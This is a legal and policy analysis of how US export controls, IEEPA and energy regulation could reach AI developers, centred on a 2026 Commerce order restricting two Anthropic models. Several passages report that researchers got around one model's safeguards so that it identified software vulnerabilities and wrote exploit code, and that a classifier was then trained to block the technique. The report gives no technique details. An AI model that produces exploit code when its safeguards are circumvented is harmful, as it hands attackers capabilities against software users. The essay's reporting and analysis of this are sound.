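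Chip controls may increase the supply of computing power in the United States. The January conditions give American customers' orders priority over sales to China, and any chip that BIS refuses to license for export can be sold to someone else. An administration worried about Chinese models would welcome this, but the controls would be counterproductive for one worried about what American developers might build.

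Officials could try to use export licenses as leverage over what companies do in the United States. A cloud company that wants to build in Brazil or sell chips to China might accept a license condition that also covered its American data centers, such as a security standard for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent because its ceilings would have depended on how an American company distributed its computing power around the world. A condition would be easiest to justify if it protected the exported chips or the models trained on them. Requiring a company to report training runs in Texas as a condition of shipping servers to Brazil would be much harder to justify. A developer that neither exports chips nor runs data centers abroad would have no reason to agree to such a condition.

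## Whether export control law reaches AI models and access to them at home

BIS cannot use chip controls to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make an American company withdraw two finished models from all users, including Americans, although the department's letter mentioned only foreigners. The department has a good argument for controlling who may obtain a model's weights, but a much weaker one for controlling who may query the model. Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days, so no court ruled on either argument.

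### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

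On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the same instrument BIS had used on Nvidia in 2022. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covers organizations not incorporated in the United States and people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter.

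Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans, because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

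The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Anthropic said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

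In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

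Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable.

### The two legal grounds

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

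1. **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, authorizes Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item covered by the regulations. BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

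The emerging-technology provision is not tied to a list of hostile countries, but it may require officials to consult other agencies and the public. The military-intelligence provision is designed for private letters to one company, but it concerns particular countries. Commerce wanted to act immediately and worldwide, but it is doubtful that either provision allows both.

### What counts as technology

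Export law covers physical goods, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of another item, while the EAR use "required" instead. Of the three categories, a model's weights fit technology best. As Rozenshtein points out, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule put some closed weights on the control list. In June 2026 that control was still in the regulations, but Commerce was not enforcing it and did not base the letter on it.

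The letter named the models themselves. If Commerce meant that literally, Mayer Brown says, it was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition in the EAR does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before Claude existed. Commerce also did not specify in the letter what other item Fable or Mythos was necessary for.

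Commerce could avoid that problem by treating a model as software, since the military-intelligence provision covers any item under the EAR. This would help it restrict users abroad but weaken its case for restricting access at home, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people can read) but not object code (the version that a computer runs). A finished model is arguably closer to object code, because even its developers cannot read the weights as instructions.

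Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers are the controlled technology. If Fable wrote working attack code, that answer might count as information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool. This is a serious argument for some answers, but most users weren't asking for anything like that. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that the letter did not refer to individual outputs or name any controlled items that they might help produce. Commerce could have required a license only for dangerous outputs. Such an order would have been easier to defend, and Anthropic might have been able to comply by improving its filters.

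### Whether a reply releases the model

Even if Fable is technology, Commerce has to show that users receive it. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets back text, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the servers. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS's cloud computing opinions and the pending Remote Access Security Act also suggest that existing law does not cover remote use.

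According to the essay, the government will probably respond by citing distillation, which means asking a model a very large number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of a technology, the government can argue that the answers together reveal that technology.

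The essay responds that people can also work backward from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet BIS does not treat the release of object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could answer that the regulations expressly exclude object code and contain no such exception for models. That is a fair reply, but distillation still doesn't justify an order this broad, because one student's question about a physics problem does not give away the model. Distillation might justify limits on bulk use, or a license requirement for customers whose traffic looks like an attempt to copy the model.

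Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the decision was based on the government's assessment of the risks of the model's "dissemination", S&P Global reported. This explains what officials were worried about, but not how answering a prompt disseminates the model.

The order's legal support is weakest where it covers foreign users in the United States. When a user in Paris gets a reply, something leaves the country, although Commerce must still show that it was a controlled item. When a French engineer in Boston gets one, nothing leaves, and the government's case depends entirely on the deemed export rule. This part of the order also led to the shutdown for Americans. If the order had covered only people outside the United States, Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign locations and kept serving American ones. It could not block users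 by nationality in the same way.

Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR exclude software that is already widely disseminated, which the Harvard Law Review essay considers a plausible defense. But this defense seems weaker for Fable than for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the public could use Fable but never had a copy of it.

### Covering every foreigner to stop a few countries

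Lutnick's letter warned that military-intelligence users could obtain the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Yet the order's breadth was unprecedented. It also applied to a Canadian accountant, a Japanese bank and a British researcher on Anthropic's own staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but usually to require licenses for dealings with specific companies.

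The government's best answer is that sensitive products reach hostile countries through friendly ones. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Canada, just as a smuggler could ship chips through Malaysia. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic could not check nationalities that evening, so officials could also argue that a narrower rule would not have worked.

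This argument is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Mayer Brown agrees that the reported hacking abilities give BIS's finding of risk some factual basis. But if weaker models that anyone could use did everything the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, a spy gained little from Fable. The wording of the regulation is also a problem. It lets BIS require a license for "specific" exports, and a requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, is hard to call specific. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for such a requirement.

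A court might still accept a worldwide restriction for a few days while officials worked out who posed a risk. The longer it lasted, the more reason a court would have to ask why Commerce had not exempted users with no apparent connection to the listed countries. The second letter exempted selected American institutions, but only after two weeks and only for Mythos.

### Approval from other agencies

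On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before identifying the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capabilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

Kessler said there was no interagency review because the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. This is a good answer if the letter rests on the military-intelligence provision. It does not fully answer the House members, who were asking how a model becomes an emerging technology.

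The government could argue from the word "interim" that officials need not finish a long consultation before imposing a temporary control, because the control would otherwise be of little use in an emergency. This seems persuasive for a short restriction imposed while the consultation gets under way. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", which could have meant years.

Kessler's testimony also left the factual basis unclear. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, handles such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but a judge would probably want to see what the government's testers wrote before the letter went out.

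Commerce could take a more orderly approach next time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, and publish the technical features that make a model a concern. All developers would then know whether their models were covered, and the department would find it harder to single one out. The department would still have to explain why using a model remotely counts as an export.

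### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was negotiating daily with the officials who could lift it, and it said publicly that it believed there had been a misunderstanding. Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology startup and Anthropic customer, sued instead. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported.

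Legion, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. It also argued that the model fell under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

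The controls ended a week after Legion filed its complaint. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the authority it claimed. Legion's law firm confirmed the withdrawal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, where Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

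### How a voluntary framework gained force

Ten days before the June 12 letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause creates no new licensing power, but it leaves Commerce's existing powers under ECRA alone. It is therefore narrower than the Federation of American Scientists suggests when it reads the order as forbidding mandatory licensing. The letter did not violate the order, though it seemed to contradict its spirit.

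Some observers had expected the framework to become less voluntary. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) that the framework could become de facto gatekeeping that favored established companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the order would give the government a benchmark for deciding when a model had become dangerous, which a mandatory system would also need.

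OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, which the company limited at the government's request, was the first major test after the letter. OpenAI told the government which partners would take part. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly. Officials had thus delayed the general release of a frontier model by at least 12 days without a letter, a license or a published standard.

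The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded on June 26 that the order had created a "de facto involuntary" approval system. The Center for American Progress, which usually takes the opposite side in debates about regulation, reached much the same conclusion in August. Officials' statements are stronger evidence for this than OpenAI's conduct alone, because the company described its limited release as a short-term step and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

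A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it now risks receiving a letter that forces it to take its main product offline the same evening. It might well win in court, but the lost sales and customers could cost more than a two-week delay. A doubtful legal power can therefore still support something close to a licensing system, at least for companies with a lot to lose.

The government also gained cooperation that it might have struggled to compel. Anthropic promised earlier access to models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. To get computing time under the DPA, officials would normally have to place a rated order and pay for it. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier work with the government, so they did not result from the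 letter alone.

#### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1 but has described the contents only in general terms. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that some of the technical tests should be classified. It argues that officials could still publish a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the government was reviewing them. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained more broadly that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

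On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act and asked for a preliminary injunction. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the group wants the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. If Protect Democracy wins, the government may have to publish documents, but the court will not decide whether export law covers access to a model.

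### From release to training

The June letter did not restrict Anthropic's computing power. The company could have used the chips that had been running Fable to serve its other models or to train the next one. Officials who worry about what people might do with a finished model can use a nationality rule to withdraw it quickly. The rule is much less useful for preventing a large training run, because a developer can train a model for months without giving any customer access to it.

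A nationality rule could affect training through a developer's foreign staff. The legal argument is stronger for staff than for customers. Engineers on a training run may work directly with source code, which the deemed export rule expressly covers, and with weights, which probably count as technology according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce would not need to rely on distillation, but it would still have to explain why an unfinished model was a controlled technology, possibly before anyone knew what it could do.

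But such a rule would restrict people, not chips. Suppose 100 of the 400 people working on a training run are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If Commerce required licenses for them, the developer could move them to other work and continue with the remaining 300. The run might slow down or have more errors, and it might stop if the company could not replace a few key specialists. Otherwise, the 100,000 chips in the data center could keep running at the same speed. The rule would not affect a developer whose whole team consisted of citizens and permanent residents.

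Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safety problems that worried the government, and that in the longer term the controls would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement after two weeks, so officials may have recognized at least the short-term problem.

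Mayer Brown suggests that if BIS applied the June letter's reasoning to companies' internal operations, those companies might need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. This could affect cloud providers as well as developers. But a technician who replaces a failed server does not usually learn anything about the model running on it, so the government would again have to explain what technology it thought the company had released.

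Officials might get more control over training by attaching conditions to the licenses. A developer that wanted to keep its foreign researchers might agree to secure its weights, keep records of who could access them and report its large training runs. The first two conditions would directly protect the technology that those employees use. A reporting duty would be harder to justify on that ground, though BIS could say it needed to know which models the licenses covered. A limit on the number of operations used in training would be harder still to justify, since a bigger training run does not by itself reveal more to a foreign employee.

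## What the International Emergency Economic Powers Act adds for cloud computing

The president can use IEEPA to regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia, which export control law does not appear to cover. IEEPA applies to services, payments and investments as well as goods, and it applies inside the United States if a foreigner has an interest in the property. It gives the president very little power over an American company that trains a model on its own chips.

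### A foreign threat and a foreign interest

A president must declare an emergency before using IEEPA. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the president can then use the powers only to deal with the foreign threat named in the declaration. The powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose", and a new threat requires a new declaration.

The president may then act on property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", if the property or the person dealing in it is subject to US jurisdiction. Under section 1702, officials can investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in such property, including buying, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. They can also block it, which means the owner keeps it but nobody may deal in it without a license. Since 2001 they have been able to block property during an investigation.

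The same section lets the president require "any person" to keep full records of these transactions and report on them under oath, before, during or after they take place. Officials could therefore demand notice of a foreign customer's training run before it starts. The quarterly reporting that BIS proposed under the DPA would have allowed a company to finish a run before reporting it.

The statute allows a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a cloud provider illegally rented 100,000 H100 chips to a prohibited customer for 29 days, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The rental would be worth

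100,000 × $2 × 24 × 29 ≈ $139 million,

so the maximum civil penalty would be about $278 million. A willful violation can also bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the DPA. A company that follows an IEEPA order in good faith is not liable for doing so, which means that a provider could cut off a customer without owing damages for breaking the contract.

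### Which computing transactions qualify

A foreign company that rents American chips has an interest in the transaction because it pays for the service, holds rights under a contract, and puts its own data and software on the machines. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order to Anthropic notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. It makes no difference whether the chips are in Virginia or in a data center that an American company runs in Malaysia.

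Foreign investment in a data center is harder to classify. The president can regulate a foreign investor's purchase of a stake, as well as the investor's shares and dividends. But a shareholder ordinarily owns part of a company, not the company's chips. The government could argue that "any interest" includes an indirect interest in everything the company owns. On this reading, the president could regulate OpenAI's training runs because SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a large investor in OpenAI. It would also let the president regulate the operations of almost every large American company, since nearly all have some foreign shareholders. A court would probably look for a closer connection, such as the investor's ownership of the building or contractual right to computing time.

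IEEPA does not cover a training run by an American company that uses its own chips, money and staff. To use the act, the president needs both a foreign threat and property in which a foreigner has an interest. Foreign spies who might try to steal the finished model are a foreign threat, but that threat does not give any foreigner an interest in the model's weights.

The chips for such a run usually come from Taiwan, however, and "importation" is one of the dealings that IEEPA covers. A president could in theory require a license to import advanced chips and make companies report their training runs as a condition, which BIS cannot do with its export controls. This would be a novel use of the act, and the president would have to explain how restricting American buyers dealt with a foreign threat. A buyer that took ownership of the chips in Taiwan could also argue that no foreigner had any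 interest in them when they reached the United States. The license requirement would not affect chips already in the country.

### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The main attempt to apply IEEPA to computing began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. According to the law firm Steptoe, Trump relied on the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order concerned "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent servers and run their own software on them. Hackers could rent American servers, attack a target and quickly move to other servers. Foreign resellers might have no record of who the hackers were.

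Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to act, as SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* reported. The department asked for public comments that September, after the deadline had passed, and did not propose a rule until January 29, 2024. By then, Biden's AI order had required it to add reports on foreign training runs. BIS published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

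#### Identity checks

The proposal would have required American cloud providers and their American resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. A provider could have applied for an exemption if it followed good security practices to prevent abuse of its services.

A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to supply some evidence too. IEEPA seems to allow this, because the president can require information that is "otherwise necessary to enforce" restrictions on foreign dealings. But this would only justify asking whether a customer is American, not what an American customer is training.

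BIS received 21 comments on its 2021 request. Commenters generally supported identity checks, though some said skilled hackers would evade them and others predicted customers would move to foreign providers. Evasion is a more serious concern for hacking than for large training runs, because someone can fairly easily rent a single server under a false name, but a customer that wants to spend $139 million will attract more attention, even if it uses a shell company.

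#### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would also have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of certain large models. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, as in export law, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by not asking. Each report would have identified at least the customer and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have had to send similar reports through their American providers, which would have had to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

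The duty applied to large models that might help someone carry out "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Commerce Department was to set the technical criteria for these models later. Until then, Biden's order covered training runs that met both its domestic thresholds, for models and for clusters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

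A provider would very likely notice a customer renting 100,000 H100s for a month. But a customer could do half the training with one provider, save the unfinished model, and finish it with another. Each provider would then see only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold for a model. BIS might have caught such a run by relying on the words "could result", or by asking providers to report smaller runs and adding them up.

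#### Cutting off customers

The proposal also set out how the commerce secretary could restrict or prohibit accounts after an investigation and consultation with other agencies. The secretary could have acted against a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying those services to people who did. If many people in a foreign jurisdiction were doing either, the secretary could have restricted accounts for everyone there. Training a powerful model would not have been sufficient grounds without evidence of hacking or similar activity.

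#### What happened to the proposal

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still describes it as proposed in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require training reports. The instruction to check identities came from his own 2021 order, which he did not revoke then. Commerce could therefore finish the identity rule, but it would probably need a new presidential order to require training reports.

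BIS has since regulated many foreign data centers through its November 2026 chip rule. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that overseas data centers serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. A data center in Malaysia may therefore have to do more to identify its Chinese customers than one in Virginia.

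### Foreign technology in American data centers

Trump declared a separate emergency in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873 over the risk that foreign adversaries would exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

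Commerce could similarly keep Chinese chips, servers or networking equipment out of American data centers, or allow them only with security measures. It could do this even if all of a data center's owners and customers were American, because the foreign interest lies in the equipment. But officials would have little reason to act against a developer that uses Nvidia chips and no Chinese equipment. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the order would have been a poor legal basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic, since Trump designed it to control foreign technology entering the country.

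### What the tariff ruling left in place

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. After declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, he set duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

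The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word, which ordinarily means controlling something by rules. But he wrote that it does not usually include taxing, and the government could not name any other statute in which it does. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

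Roberts also looked at the words around "regulate". He concluded that each of the nine verbs in the provision authorizes a distinct way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and that none of them authorizes raising revenue. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, made the same point with arithmetic. The provision has nine verbs and 11 kinds of dealing, which combine to give

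9 × 11 = 99 permitted actions.

None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to impose tariffs would be "the odd man out", but Kagan thought import quotas and quarantines would fit. The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach this result. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, while the other three thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

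The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, which seems right for cloud computing too. The Court did not limit the blocking power. Roberts gave examples of normal uses of IEEPA, such as past orders that blocked diamonds from Sierra Leone and prohibited dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. An order freezing a Chinese company's account with an American cloud provider would resemble those orders. The power to require records and reports comes from a different paragraph of IEEPA, which the Court had no reason to interpret. Identity checks also fit Roberts's description well, because a cloud provider with foreign customers is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce.

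The ruling makes some other measures harder to defend. The president probably could not use IEEPA to tax foreign customers for each hour they use American chips. Roberts's description also weakens the case for regulating a developer's training inside the United States because the developer has a foreign shareholder. The Court declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so it left open whether the president could require licenses for imported chips.

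A company that wins such an argument may still have to comply for a long time first. The lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president directly or indirectly restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". This exemption is called the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, Congress added it in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The examples in the text include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs.

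In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia cited the exemption in blocking Trump's use of IEEPA and the 2019 technology emergency to restrict the video app TikTok. They found that the restrictions would probably interfere with the flow of informational materials, including users' videos.

#### Model weights

A developer could argue that a file of model weights is information, whatever its format. The exemption's list of examples is not exhaustive, and it includes CD-ROMs, which companies often used to distribute software. This argument is most convincing for weights that a company has published for anyone to download, because that is close to ordinary publication. The government could reply that people use weights to operate a machine, while most of the examples in the exemption are things people read, look at or listen to.

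The exemption also excludes materials "otherwise controlled for export" under two provisions of an older export law. Congress repealed those provisions in 2018, in the law that created ECRA, but did not update the reference. The government can argue that Congress meant the exclusion to cover materials controlled under ECRA, while a developer can point out that the text still refers only to the repealed provisions. If the government is right, it could restrict weights under IEEPA once they were subject to export controls, though those controls would reduce its need for IEEPA.

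#### Outputs and computing time

A model's written answer looks even more like information than its weights do. Legion LegalTech made both arguments in its lawsuit over Fable, but the case ended without a ruling. The government's best response may be that the answer does not exist until a user asks for it. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only "preexisting" informational materials. The statute contains no such limit, so a court might not accept that response. IEEPA separately protects personal communications, but only if they involve no "transfer of anything of value", so this protection is less useful for a paid service.

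A court would probably treat a ban on renting chips to a foreign company as a limit on the use of a machine, not on information. A company that trains a model in Virginia could argue that the ban indirectly restricts information because the company could no longer download the finished weights, and the TikTok rulings give this argument some support. But computers always produce information, so accepting the argument would exempt almost every restriction on renting them. The argument is even weaker against identity checks and reporting requirements, which do not stop any information from crossing the border.

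### Chinese customers and American developers

Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the House-passed bill on remote access, argued that "physical export controls" do not stop China from using American technology through the cloud, as Tang reported. For data centers in the United States, a president could largely close this gap under IEEPA without waiting for the Senate. The president could declare an emergency over China's use of American chips for AI and require a license for large cloud rentals to Chinese-owned companies. Commerce could use the threshold in its November rule. Unlike a permanent power under ECRA, these restrictions would normally lapse unless the president renewed the emergency every year.

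The president could also use IEEPA against companies that copy American models through distillation. The proposed *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the president block all the US property of foreign companies that Commerce identifies as doing this. Officials would freeze a company's bank accounts and contracts because it had copied a model, and would not have to show that a model's answer is an export, as they would under ECRA. A president could probably do much of this under existing law by declaring a suitable emergency, but the amendment would give clearer legal support.

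IEEPA would be much less useful to an administration worried about an American developer's own model. The administration could try to restrict the developer's foreign customers, as Commerce did under export law in June. If providers verified every customer's nationality, which Anthropic could not do at the time, they could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. The restriction would then be easier to enforce but less likely to take a model off the American market. Either way, the developer could continue training its next model on its own chips.

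## What energy regulators can demand of data centers

A developer that trains models on its own chips still needs electricity, so energy regulators have some power over companies that export controls and IEEPA barely affect. Regulators can make a data center disclose how much power it expects to use, install monitoring equipment and accept disconnection during grid emergencies, usually by placing requirements on its utility. They have no clear power to require a data center to disclose what its chips are computing, and even less to refuse electricity to a developer because its model might be dangerous.

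### Who controls a data center's power

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The Act leaves retail sales, local distribution lines, and the siting of buildings and power plants to the states. A data center normally buys power at retail, so a state commission oversees its rates, and state or local officials decide whether its owner may build it.

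Regional grid operators run the transmission network in much of the country. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has a cluster of data centers. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Before a large customer connects, PJM or the utility that owns the lines studies whether the network needs new equipment. PJM's rules are in its tariff, a public document of prices and terms that FERC can reject or change. Most of Texas has a separate grid, and FERC does not regulate its transmission rates.

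The Energy secretary has emergency powers over electricity supply and can propose rules to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The commission, which Congress made independent, must act on a proposal but does not have to adopt it. In January 2018 it unanimously rejected Energy Secretary Rick Perry's plan to support coal and nuclear plants.

### The proposal to connect large loads

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this procedure to seek national rules for connecting "large loads", meaning customers that draw a lot of power. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) set the threshold at more than 20 megawatts, the size at which FERC already treats a generator as large. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026. Under his proposal, large loads would have paid the full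 cost of the network upgrades they needed. Those willing to cut their use on request would have gotten faster connection studies, possibly within 60 days.

Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically claimed jurisdiction over connections for electricity users, but gave four reasons why it could:

1. Connecting a large load is a critical part of transmission service, as FERC has long held for generators.
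2. These connections directly affect wholesale rates.
3. The rules would leave retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states.
4. Any other reading would conflict with the act's purposes, because a large load connects to the transmission system in order to use it.

The first argument has some support, since courts have accepted FERC's authority over how generators connect. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs FERC's Revised Grid Hookup Policy* reports one such ruling. But a generator connects to sell wholesale power, which FERC regulates, while a data center usually connects to buy retail power, which states regulate. The third argument may reassure the states, but it gives FERC no new authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) described lawsuits over jurisdiction as highly likely if FERC adopted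 such rules.

### What FERC did instead

FERC has not adopted the national rule. On June 18, 2026, it sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. FERC gave each operator and its transmission owners 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes, and 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. It suggested that PJM define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that the orders concern connections above 69 kilovolts, which excludes most local lines.

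Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC's show-cause orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). However, Larry Gasteiger, head of the transmission group WIRES, said the orders avoid the delays of a long rulemaking (Bloomberg Law, *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*).

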